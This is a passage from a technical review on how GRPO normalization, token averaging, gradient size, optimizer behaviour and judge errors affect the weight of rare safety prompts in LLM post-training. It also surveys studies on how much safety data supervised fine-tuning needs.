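| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% → 15.5% | 35.1% → 27.7% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% → 24.7% | 57.0% → 31.9% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% → 16.1% | 52.3% → 18.8% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

Plain GRPO clearly taught the models something. The two DeepSeek models improved most. They started out failing on about half of HarmBench, and informative groups are most common when the failure rate is near one half. The average for Qwen3-4B got worse because of a single test set, StrongREJECT, on which harmful responses rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became much safer on harmful prompts but refused a quarter of the harmless ones, and missing signal on harmful prompts doesn't explain those refusals.

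These main runs also used continuous scores from a reward model instead of pass-or-fail rewards, so a group of eight unsafe answers usually still produces a gradient, but that gradient favours the least bad answer. On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues tried three existing methods for repairing groups without signal, and the average errors were between 16.1% and 16.5%, no better than with plain GRPO. This is probably because rescaling the advantages in a group without a safe answer cannot show the model what a safe answer looks like. Chen and colleagues' own remedy includes training on safe reference answers.

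### What the division changes

The discussion so far has not involved dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight rollouts with one failure, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Without the division, the failure has an advantage of −0.875 and each safe rollout has +0.125. With it, the advantages are −2.65 and +0.38, about three times as large. In an evenly split group, the division only doubles the advantages. The division therefore makes the weight of a single-failure group, relative to an evenly split one, about one and a half times as large.

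Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that group normalization changes the training objective. With pass-or-fail rewards, plain policy gradient maximizes the average pass rate p over prompts. GRPO would instead maximize the average of 2·arcsin(√p), whose slope is the factor 1/√(p(1 − p)), if it used each prompt's exact standard deviation. Under this objective, cutting a failure rate from 2% to 1% counts about four times as much as cutting it from 50% to 49%, whereas the two count equally under the plain objective.

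Groups of eight lose most of this benefit for rare failures, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation that eight pass-or-fail rewards can have is 0.33, even when the true standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.03. Davis and Recht also derive the expected gradient for finite groups. The table applies their formula to groups of eight and shows the average factor by which GRPO multiplies a prompt's true policy gradient. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the factor is 0.875 in every row.

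| Failure rate q | Exact standard deviation | Estimated from 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 2.6 |

For very rare failures, the factor approaches √(G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts per group. This limit is 2.65 for groups of eight and 7.9 for groups of 64. With groups of eight, cutting a failure rate from 2% to 1% counts only about 1.4 times as much as cutting it from 50% to 49%.

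The same limit affects the speed of learning. With the exact standard deviation, each halving of a small failure rate would take about 1.4 times as long as the last. With groups of eight, once failures are rare, each halving takes twice as long as the last, just as it does without the division. The division still makes each halving about three times as fast, so for these prompts it acts much like tripling the learning rate.

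### Arguments for dividing

Ge and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation helps because it adapts the step size to each prompt. In their model, the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to its reward variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A prompt with a very high or very low success rate therefore has a flatter objective, so it can safely take the larger step that the division produces. They prove a faster convergence bound for GRPO than for the same method without the division when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4. In real training runs, they found a correlation of 0.41 between estimated curvature and reward variance when both were measured at the same point in training, and almost none when they were measured at different points.

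The theory assumes exact gradients and a single correct answer to each question. The second assumption fits a math problem better than a harmful request, which has many safe answers. The experiments are more informative. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the division improved results by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones by step 300. A 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems did about equally well with or without the division. Most of its groups had no gradient, and the remaining problems were similar to one another.

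A safety set on which the model rarely fails resembles that second case. Nearly all of its informative groups have exactly one failure, so the division multiplies them all by the same number. The division can still change how much these groups count relative to mathematics prompts in the same batch, but these experiments didn't test that effect.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates how far the best policy would move from the initial one if training balanced the reward against a penalty for moving. With raw pass-or-fail rewards, this distance is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's safe rate, so the policy would move about 25 times less on a prompt with a 99% safe rate than on one at 50%. With rewards divided by their exact standard deviation, the distance is about the same for all prompts. These results are approximations that assume a strong penalty, and they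 become less accurate as p approaches 0 or 1, including when failures are rare.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain probability, since all of these objectives have the same optimum if a model is flexible enough to be safe on every prompt. They compare choosing an objective to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, where the better one depends on the task. For safety, there is a practical reason to make rare failures count more, but developers could do that by weighting the prompts explicitly.

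### Arguments against dividing

The main objection is that the division amplifies noise. Wang and colleagues split a prompt's reward variance, RV, into real differences between responses and random error in the reward itself, with variance σ². They prove that after the division, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least

(1/G) · (σ² / RV) · E‖∇ log π‖²

and conclude that prompts with little reward variance get disproportionately noisy updates. The bound is less alarming than it looks. RV includes σ², so the ratio can never exceed 1. With a perfectly consistent pass-or-fail rule, σ is zero and the bound says nothing. Dividing by a known standard deviation also scales a prompt's signal and noise equally, which leaves that prompt's own signal-to-noise ratio unchanged.

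Dividing by the group's standard deviation mainly harms learning from the rest of the batch. In the worst case, all the reward differences within a group are error, and the division gives this error as much influence as the genuine differences in other groups. Suppose all eight rollouts refuse a harmful request, and a reward model gives four of them 0.90 and the other four 0.91. The division scales their advantages from ±0.005 to ±1, the same as if four had refused and four had complied.

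*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this problem in mathematics training, where a small penalty for long reasoning created tiny reward differences among correct answers. Dividing by the standard deviation turned these differences into full-sized advantages for brevity. The solution was to subtract only the mean. A milder option is to enlarge ε, the constant that GRPO software adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With ε = 0.1, the eight refusals would get advantages of about ±0.05, while an evenly split pass-or-fail group would keep ±0.83. Davis and Recht confirm that a larger ε moves GRPO's objective back towards the plain probability.

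*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division can change what a model learns as well as how noisily it learns. Models were trained to predict the probability of random outcomes. Standard GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while GRPO without the division, PPO and a third method produced well-calibrated predictions. Prediction is quite different from refusing harmful requests, but the result is a reason for caution with any reward that has a large random component.

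Evidence from Xu and Ding is often relevant to this dispute but does not settle it. They list error in estimating the standard deviation as a source of noise in GRPO, and they found that advantages in GRPO's informative groups varied more than raw rewards did. But they measured the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation. Some of the extra variation also comes from selecting only informative groups, since those are groups with varied rewards. Their alternative method beat GRPO by 3.4 points when the model answered each problem 32 times and the most common answer counted, but by only 0.3 points in average accuracy. The method changed the baseline, the scaling and the choice of prompts together, so it is unknown how much the division contributed to either difference.

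The effect of group normalization on safety training seems to depend on the reward. With reliable pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare failures somewhat more weight and does little harm. When answers get graded scores, trivial differences between safe answers can dominate the safety prompts' part of the update, and this risk grows as real failures become rarer.

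### Good answers that the group misses

A finite group can also miss rare good responses. Suppose that on a harmful prompt the model gives a curt refusal 98% of the time, a refusal with a useful alternative 1% of the time, and an unsafe answer 1% of the time. Both refusals get a reward of 1. A typical informative group of eight then has seven curt refusals and one unsafe answer. The update makes curt refusals more likely, and because the probabilities must sum to one, the useful refusal becomes less likely even though it earns the same reward.

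In a simple model with a separate parameter for each kind of response and a learning rate of 1, one such update lowers the probability of the useful refusal from 1% to 0.90%. If the update also divides by the standard deviation, the probability falls to 0.72% instead. A reward that also scores helpfulness would favour the useful refusal, but only in the 7.7% of groups that contain one.

The AI-safety research group Geodesic simulated this kind of model with three possible actions, two of which earned the same high reward. The simulation used GRPO's update without the division. Runs that started with equal probabilities for the two good actions came to favour different ones, depending on which they happened to sample early. An action that is sampled more often receives larger updates, which make it more likely still. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the differences between runs,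 but they don't remove this feedback, because even the exact gradient widens the gap when one good action starts out more likely than the other.

Geodesic stresses that the simulation doesn't prove language models behave this way. A language model's responses share parameters, so training on curt refusals could make useful refusals more likely too.

Graded rewards make the problem worse on prompts that the model nearly always gets wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being safe, 92% of groups of eight contain no safe answers. Nearly all of these groups have no effect under pass-or-fail rewards, but under graded rewards each one reinforces its least bad unsafe answers, which may make safe answers even less likely.

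### Errors of the safety judge

The calculations above assume that the reward correctly identifies unsafe responses. In practice, the reward usually comes from another model acting as a judge, and when failures are rare, most of the penalties can be mistakes even if the judge is good. Suppose 1% of rollouts are unsafe, and the judge detects 90% of them but also flags 2% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 rollouts, it penalizes 90 that are unsafe and 198 that are safe, so about 69% of the penalized rollouts are safe.

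These errors also make the training data seem more informative than it is. With groups of eight, they raise the proportion of groups with two different rewards from 7.7% to 21%, but two-thirds of the groups in that 21% contain no unsafe response. Counting groups with different rewards is therefore a misleading way to monitor safety training when the judge makes false alarms.

Surprisingly, the expected gradient may survive almost intact. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analysed rewards that flip at random, with a probability that depends only on the prompt and on whether the response is truly good. If an unsafe response passes with probability a and a safe one fails with probability b, the expected reward is

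a + (1 − a − b) · p

Its gradient is the true gradient multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.88 in the example. False alarms are equally likely for every kind of safe response, so their effects cancel on average. But the reward variance nearly triples, which roughly halves the signal-to-noise ratio, so the run needs about 3.6 times as many rollouts to compensate.

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the larger variance also shrinks the expected update, in this case to about half of what a perfect judge would give, assuming the standard deviation is known exactly. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training then converges to a lower success rate, because the reward has less effect while the penalty for drifting from the reference model is unchanged. The model still ends up better than the reference.

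Real judges make errors less evenly than this. If the error rates differ between prompts, the gradient shrinks more on some prompts than on others, and a judge that never recognizes one kind of harm removes that kind from training. If the errors depend on the wording or content of the response, they also change the gradient's direction. Suppose the same 2% false-alarm rate comes entirely from refusals that offer an alternative. These refusals make up 4% of safe answers, and the judge flags half of them. The judge then penalizes them more than twice as often as it penalizes unsafe answers, and the model learns to stop offering alternatives. This is a bias in the gradient, so averaging over more rollouts does not remove it.

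Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, found systematic errors of this kind in a commercial safety judge called Jev. On one human-labelled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and made no confident false alarms. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 responses. If the first classifier's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed only about three. Adding a similar judge would therefore catch fewer of the errors than one might hope.

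Lee and colleagues then used GRPO to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a pool of prompts that was 40% harmful. When the reward was Jev's estimated probability that the response was safe, the amount of harm that Jev confidently rated safe fell in all 11 runs. In most runs it fell more slowly than the harm Jev detected, so it made up a growing share of the remaining harm. The models still became safer overall despite Jev's blind spot. But when Lee and colleagues converted Jev's probability into a pass-or-fail reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently rated safe rose in both runs.

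## Why a prompt's share of the batch is not its share of the update

Safety prompts that make up 5% of the batch may contribute more or less than 5% of the update, even with a perfect judge and batches so large that noise hardly matters. Their *update share* also depends on how the training code averages over answers of different lengths, how large each task's gradients are, how the code scales the rewards, and how the optimizer turns the gradient into an update. These effects are systematic, so more rollouts don't remove them.

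### Averaging over responses or over tokens

A model writes its response one token at a time, so ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is a sum with one term per token. GRPO multiplies every term by the response's advantage. Responses vary widely in length, and developers use several rules to combine their terms.

- The original GRPO divides each response's sum by that response's length, then averages over responses.
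- *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides the sum for a whole group by the number of tokens in that group.
- A whole-batch token average divides by the number of tokens in the entire batch.
- Dr. GRPO, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed, divides by a constant such as the maximum response length.

Suppose 5% of prompts are safety prompts with 200-token answers, and the rest are reasoning problems with 6,000-token answers. A batch of 100 prompts with one answer each then has 1,000 safety tokens and 570,000 reasoning tokens, so the safety answers make up about 0.18% of the tokens.

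The safety prompts' share of the tokens would be a fair measure of their weight in supervised fine-tuning, where every token is a separate target. In reinforcement learning, one reward covers the whole response, and the policy gradient measures how the average reward changes as the parameters change. An answer 30 times as long does not necessarily have a gradient 30 times as large. The table gives the safety prompts' share of the update in two extreme cases. It assumes that the gradients differ only because of length, and it adds up their sizes without regard to direction.

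| Averaging rule | Policy gradient does not grow with length | Policy gradient grows in proportion to length |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 61% | 5% |
| DAPO, as published | 61% | 5% |
| Whole-batch token average | 5% | 0.18% |
| Dr. GRPO | 5% | 0.18% |

So whether the safety prompts lose out depends on what the method is compared with. The whole-batch average and Dr. GRPO follow the gradient of the average reward, which counts every prompt equally, so their result is arguably the intended one. But switching from the original GRPO to either of them cuts the weight of safety prompts relative to the others by a factor of 30, in both columns.

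He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, argue for something like the first column. In their analysis, the expected gradient does not depend on the length of the response, while its variance grows in proportion to length. They checked the variance by sampling 128 answers to a mathematics question from a 7-billion-parameter model. Their claim about the expected gradient rests on theory and covers only answers to the same question, so it doesn't establish that learning to refuse and learning to prove theorems involve equally large gradients.

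If they are right about the variance, 0.18% still matters because it is the safety prompts' share of the noise under whole-batch averaging. If each ordinary token is as noisy along the safety direction u as each safety token, mixing in the reasoning problems cuts the signal-to-noise ratio for safety to 4% of its value with safety prompts alone. If all answers were equally long, the ratio would be 22% of that value. Under the original GRPO, it is 78%, because dividing by length shrinks the noise from long answers. The averaging rule can therefore affect noise more than a large change in the safety share f.

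The name "DAPO" can refer to different averaging rules. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) read DAPO's formula as giving each prompt equal weight, which matches the published equation, but He and colleagues describe DAPO as dividing by the tokens in a batch. The "dapo" option in the training library Swift divides by all response tokens on all processors, according to Swift's *Loss Types* page. In the example, two developers who both report using DAPO could therefore differ thirtyfold in how much a safety prompt counts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends checking the averaging code before trusting the equation.

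Training code for agents often splits one rollout into several samples, for instance one per call to the model. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) notes that most frameworks then average over samples or tokens rather than rollouts. If an ordinary task yields ten samples and a refusal yields one, safety prompts that make up 5% of the mix supply about 0.5% of the samples. Averaging within each rollout before averaging across rollouts restores the 5%. *Agent Lightning v1.0* favors this rule because the number of samples often depends on incidental technical details.

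### Short refusals, long answers and reasoning

The averaging rule also matters within a single safety group. Suppose one rollout refuses curtly in 50 tokens, another uses 400 tokens to refuse, explain the danger and offer an alternative, and both get the same reward. The original GRPO gives each token of the curt refusal eight times as much weight. Liu and colleagues describe how dividing by length favours brevity among good answers and penalizes long bad answers less than short ones. In safety training, this pushes the model towards curt refusals and pushes it less strongly away from long unsafe answers.

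Averaging over tokens removes this preference but introduces a different asymmetry, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Balanced Aggregation*. If four rollouts refuse in 200 tokens and four comply in 1,000, the advantage per token is on average the same size for both, but the unsafe answers contain five times as many tokens. The group's update then mostly lowers the probability of unsafe text rather than raising that of refusals. Huang and colleagues call this a bias and propose averaging over the tokens of good and bad answers separately, then weighting the two averages by the number of responses. This balances the update and may make training more stable, but it departs from the average-reward objective, whose policy gradient is the plain sum over tokens.

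When the model reasons before answering, the four rules give more similar update shares. If it reasons for 2,000 tokens before its 200-token refusal, the safety prompts supply 1.9% of the tokens instead of 0.18%. Under the original GRPO, their update share in the first column of the table falls from 61% to 13%. If the model reasoned as long on safety prompts as on mathematics, all four rules would give 5%. The refusal also becomes a small part of the response. Under the original GRPO, each refusal token has a weight of 1/2,200 instead of 1/200, and most of the update concerns the reasoning that led to the refusal.

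Developers have mostly chosen between these rules by their results on mathematics, where the differences are small. Adding the token-level loss to *DAPO*'s recipe raised the score on a set of competition problems from 41 to 42. In Huang and colleagues' runs, token averaging peaked slightly higher than response averaging with one model trained on DAPO's problems (36.0% against 35.8% accuracy) and slightly lower with another (48.8% against 49.5%). Khatri and colleagues found that equal weight per prompt gave the best long-run performance. None of these comparisons tested what happens to a minority of prompts with much shorter answers, so a developer who picks a rule because it helps mathematics may change the weight of safety prompts without noticing.

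### Gradients of different sizes

Tasks can also differ in gradient size for reasons other than length. Wu, Samanta and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured this in GRPO training (*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, 2025). They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. One set of runs mixed programming, a number puzzle called Countdown, competition mathematics (the MATH dataset) and questions about financial tables. Another mixed basic arithmetic, MATH and a harder mathematics collection called DeepScaleR. Each prompt was equally likely to come from any task in the mix, so differences in dataset size played no role.

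To exclude noise from the measurement, Wu and colleagues split each batch in half, computed a gradient for each half, and took the inner product of the two gradients. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average the inner product equals the squared length of the expected gradient. The squared length of the whole batch's gradient would be too large, because noise across so many parameters inflates it. To save computation, they used only the gradients of the last attention block.

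With the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH, and the squared gradient for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other mathematics tasks. The gradients themselves were therefore up to about 3.9 and 5.7 times as long.

Faster learning did not justify the large gradients. Programming had the largest gradients and some of the smallest gains in reward. Arithmetic kept its large gradients in the second half of training, when it was improving least. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but not across tasks. Neither accuracy nor the length of prompts and responses explained the differences between tasks. Wu and colleagues had expected length not to matter because their loss averages over tokens. But according to He and colleagues' analysis, dividing by length would itself shrink the gradients of tasks with long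 answers, so length may have contributed even though the six datasets showed no consistent pattern.

The team then drew more prompts from tasks with larger gradients, while keeping each task's chance of being drawn at 10% or more. This lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons, although it should have raised it if gradient size were a good guide to what the model can still learn. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the four different tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the mathematics tasks. The exception was the smaller Qwen model on mathematics, which improved from 63.3% to 64.2%.

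This is good evidence against using gradient size to allocate training. It is weaker evidence that the original imbalance did harm, because Wu and colleagues did not train a model with the gradients equalized. Their experiments included no safety task, so whether safety gradients are larger or smaller than those of other tasks still has to be measured. If safety prompts made up 5% of the batch, they would contribute 23% of the summed gradient length if their gradients were 5.7 times as long as those of other tasks, but only 0.9% if the other tasks' gradients were 5.7 times as long as theirs. One measurement would not be enough, because the safety gradient shrinks as failures become rare.

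### One scale for the whole batch

Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation puts different tasks on a common scale. Many developers instead subtract the group mean and divide by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. Liu and colleagues call batch-wide normalization the usual practice in reinforcement learning, and Mistral used a version of it to train the reasoning model described in *Magistral* (2025).

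Suppose mathematics answers are worth 1 or 0 and half are correct, so each reward is 0.5 from its group mean. A safety reward model gives safe answers 0.6 and unsafe ones 0.4, so in an evenly split group each reward is 0.1 from the mean. Group normalization divides these differences by each group's own standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±1 for both kinds of prompt. If 5% of the prompts concern safety, the batch-wide standard deviation is about 0.49, and dividing by that instead gives advantages of ±1.02 for mathematics and ±0.20 for safety. The safety prompts lose four-fifths of their relative weight because their reward model uses a narrower range.

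Safety prompts can also get too much weight. If developers scored unsafe answers at −5 and safe ones at 0, the advantages would be about ±3.4 for safety and ±0.67 for mathematics. Multiplying all safety rewards by a constant has no effect under group normalization, but it changes how much safety counts under batch-wide normalization. It does the same with no normalization, because a common divisor rescales every prompt equally. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used training library, warns that without scaling, the size of the update depends on the raw reward scale and the composition of the batch.

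Batch-wide normalization does help with graded safety scores, because it keeps trivial differences small. In the earlier example of eight refusals scored at 0.90 or 0.91, group normalization turned these differences into advantages of ±1. A batch-wide standard deviation of 0.49 would make them ±0.01. But batch-wide normalization also removes the extra weight that group normalization gives to rare failures, so the better choice depends on whether the scores are noisy and whether their scale reflects how much the developers care about safety.

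Published comparisons do not help much with this choice. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance with group, batch-wide and no normalization, and so did *Magistral*. But Khatri and colleagues tested on mathematics problems with rewards of +1 and −1, so there were no differences in reward scale for normalization to correct or preserve.

Neither kind of normalization compensates for a task having few prompts. In *DISCO Balances the Scales*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 4,000 prompts from four domains, using GRPO with groups of four. When one domain supplied 75% of the prompts and each of the others about 8%, the model did best on the common domain. Cutting a domain from 25% of the prompts, its share in a balanced mix, to about 8% lowered its scores by less than 2 points on four of the five test sets and by at most 2.7 on the other. These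 losses are expected but modest, and they combine the effects of a smaller share of each update and fewer prompts. Filtering out zero-advantage groups can shift the mix further because tasks differ in how many such groups they have (*Multi-Task GRPO*, 2026).

### How Adam treats rare gradients

The gradient that emerges from all this averaging is still not the update. Adam, the optimizer introduced earlier, keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Apart from a correction early in training, the parameter then moves by

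η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all of a parameter's gradients by the same number changes m and √v equally, so it hardly affects the step.

This can greatly help rare examples. If only safety prompts affect a parameter and their gradient is steady, cutting the safety share from 5% to 1% makes the gradient five times smaller but leaves the step the same size. If the gradient appears in only a fraction *a* of the steps, the average of m scales with *a* and √v scales roughly with √*a*, so the average movement scales roughly with √*a*. A gradient that appears once in 100 steps would therefore move the parameter about a tenth as fast as one that appears in every step, rather than a hundredth as fast.

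Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found this kind of benefit in supervised learning. They trained a small GPT-2 model to predict text and grouped the words by frequency. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on all groups. They also trained on an image dataset with 10 classes of about 5,000 examples each and roughly 10,000 classes of 5 examples each. Gradient descent again made almost no progress on the rare classes, which were half of the data. This happened even when every step used the full dataset, so sampling noise could not be the cause.

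Their simplest explanation is a model in which each class k has its own parameter w_k and the same loss, w_k²/2, weighted by the class's frequency π_k. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η,

w_k(t) = (1 − η·π_k)^t · w_k(0)

With a learning rate of η = 1 and frequencies of 95% and 5%, one step removes 95% of the common class's error, while halving the rare class's error takes about 14 steps. Raising the learning rate enough to help the rare class would make the common one unstable. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, as Adam roughly does when gradients are steady, moves both parameters at the same speed.

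Safety behaviour probably doesn't have its own parameters to the same extent. When common tasks also affect a parameter, their gradients determine most of v. Suppose the safety prompts contribute a steady 0.05 to the gradient and the other prompts contribute noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average step towards safety is then about 0.05η, compared with η for a parameter affected by safety prompts alone. Halving the safety share halves this step, so Adam doesn't compensate for rarity on shared parameters.

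We don't know which case is closer to real safety training. Zhu and colleagues found near-zero cosines between the updates for different tasks, but this doesn't settle the question, because two updates can be orthogonal and still change all the same parameters. Ding and colleagues found neurons that several tasks used heavily, which suggests at least some sharing.

The constant ε can also take away Adam's advantage. If a rarely used parameter has gradients of about 10⁻⁹ and ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the step is about a tenth of its normal size. Khatri and colleagues set ε to 10⁻¹⁵ to avoid suppressing small gradients. They were concerned with training in general rather than rare tasks, but a small share of safety examples makes the safety gradients smaller and the problem more likely.

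### Clipping the length of the gradient

Before Adam sees the gradient, training code commonly limits its total length. If the length exceeds a threshold c, the code multiplies the whole gradient by c divided by the length. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a threshold of 1. (This is separate from GRPO's own clipping rule.)

Clipping keeps the direction of the gradient, so it doesn't change each prompt's share of the update within a step. But it reduces the weight of steps with large gradients, which puts any task whose gradients are rare and large at a disadvantage. Suppose the other prompts produce a gradient of length 0.8 in every step, and one step in ten also has a safety gradient of length 3 at right angles to it. The combined gradient in that step has length 3.1, so clipping it to a threshold of 1 scales both parts down to about a third. Over ten steps, clipping reduces the safety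 prompts' contribution by about two-thirds, from 3 to 0.97, and the other prompts' contribution by about 7%, from 8 to 7.5.

Those figures describe the gradient that reaches the optimizer. For parameters that only safety prompts affect, Adam largely undoes the reduction, because clipping shrinks m and √v by similar proportions. For shared parameters, where other tasks determine v, most of the reduction remains. Kunstner and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Rescaling the whole gradient did less to close the gap between rare and common classes than changing its direction parameter by parameter.

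A single safety group in a batch of 32 will seldom dominate the gradient like this, but short answers make it more likely. Under the original GRPO and He and colleagues' estimate of the variance, a 200-token response produces about 5.5 times as much noise as a 6,000-token response. A step with four safety prompts would then have a gradient norm about twice that of a step with none. If the clipping threshold were just above the gradient norm of an ordinary step, clipping would roughly halve the update in the steps with the most safety prompts.

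## How much safety data supervised fine-tuning needs

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler test of whether a model can learn from rare safety examples. Each example comes with a finished answer, and training makes that answer more probable, so there are no rollouts, rewards or groups. Batches are still random, and ordinary examples far outnumber the safety ones. If a model can learn safe behavior here when only 1% of the examples are safety examples, then being outnumbered does not by itself prevent learning.

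Most of the recent studies start with a model that already refuses many harmful requests. Further training on harmless tasks such as school mathematics tends to weaken that behaviour, so researchers mix in safety examples to preserve it.

### Early experiments

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety examples therefore made up between zero and about 10% of the training data. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers became rarer, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

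Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, worked on a much smaller scale, with 20,000 ordinary instructions. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models much safer. With more safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared training mixes with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. The 15% mix reduced harm in several languages with little loss of general quality. The comparison included no mix between 0% and 15%, so it can't show whether 3% would have done as well.

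### A dose-response curve

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested small amounts of safety data in finer steps. They added safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for three passes over the mix. The table shows how often the model then gave unsafe answers to attack prompts from SALAD-Bench, a safety test set. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

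| Safety examples | Safety share | Random selection | Refusals only, balanced across harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Most of the improvement in safety came from the first 250 examples. The last few hundred added little, while refusals of harmless prompts kept rising with the number of examples.

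These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that noise from common examples drowns out rare ones. With 250 safety examples, a typical batch of 128 contained one or two of them, and the run took only about 475 steps. If the safety gradient had a mean a tenth of its standard deviation and overlapped fully with other tasks, as in the earlier noise calculation, the accumulated signal would have been only 0.3 times the noise. Yet the attack success rate fell by three-quarters, and it differed little between random selections of the examples. Either the gradients from supervised safety examples must therefore be more consistent than that calculation assumed, or ordinary examples must interfere less.

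### Why the same share gives different results

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) settled on a safety share of 10%. Their method has the model write harmful requests and answer them, then replaces its unsafe answers with refusals. They fine-tuned four models on five tasks each. Mixing in this data at a 10% share cut the average rate of harmful responses from 6.3% to 0.6% for Llama 3 and from 45.5% to 13.7% for Mistral. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a point, although Mistral lost 9 points on one task, where results varied widely between runs.

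When Fang, Zhou and Chen raised the share of safety data towards 30%, harm increased again in most cases. After mathematics training, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, rose from 0.9% to 8.1%, still far below the 22.9% without any safety data. The researchers suggest that the extra data introduced noise and blurred the model's safety boundaries.

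The composition of the safety data may have changed too. The team wanted half of the examples to be "difficult", meaning that the model had originally answered unsafely, but usually fewer than 10% of the generated examples qualified, so a larger mix could run short of difficult ones. A shortage would matter because a 10% mix with no difficult examples lowered Llama 3's average harm only to 5.0%.

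In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one safety example for every 100 task examples. Averaged over seven tasks, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 20.2% of the time after training without safety data. Random examples from Aegis, a public dataset, lowered this to 7.5%, but random examples from another public dataset, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.2%. Using more BeaverTails examples made the models even less safe.

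The probable cause is that some of the "safe" answers in these datasets are unsafe. In one example from *DataRx*, the reference answer to a question about slipping an insect into someone's food begins to describe the easiest way to do it. Imitating such answers makes the model less safe, and adding more of them makes this effect more reliable. Fang, Zhou and Chen removed the BeaverTails answers labelled unsafe, but a 10% mix of the remaining answers still raised Llama 3's average harm to 31.6%.

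Selecting examples helps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of each reference answer with that of its own answer, and chose the examples where the reference was more clearly a refusal. With BeaverTails at the same 1% share, this cut Llama 3's attack success rate from 59.2% to 13.7%. Even with Aegis, larger shares sometimes made a model less safe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the examples covered too few kinds of harm and that the model overfitted to them.

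The effect of a 1% share of safety data also depended on the task that made up the other 99%. With Aegis, the attack success rate for Mistral fell from 75.6% to 16.4% when the task was multiple-choice sentence completion, but only from 81.9% to 80.7% when it was programming. Llama 3 showed a similar contrast. One possible reason is that the supervised loss averages over tokens. A 20-token refusal makes up about 17% of the tokens if the other 100 answers are single letters, but less than 0.1% if they are 300-token programs. The study didn't test this explanation, and Qwen2.5 doesn't fit it, because its attack success rate fell most with programming.

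The wording of the safe answers also matters. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed refusals with answers that discuss the particular request. On a matched batch of four harmful prompts, the fixed refusal produced a gradient in the model's output layer eight times as long as the one from the request-specific answers. Models learned fixed refusals within about 100 steps, roughly as fast as they learned an arbitrary unrelated sentence.

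But this fast learning did not last when the models were trained further on school mathematics. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the model trained on request-specific answers. A test immediately after safety training can therefore make a small amount of data look more adequate than it is.

### Share, number and repetition

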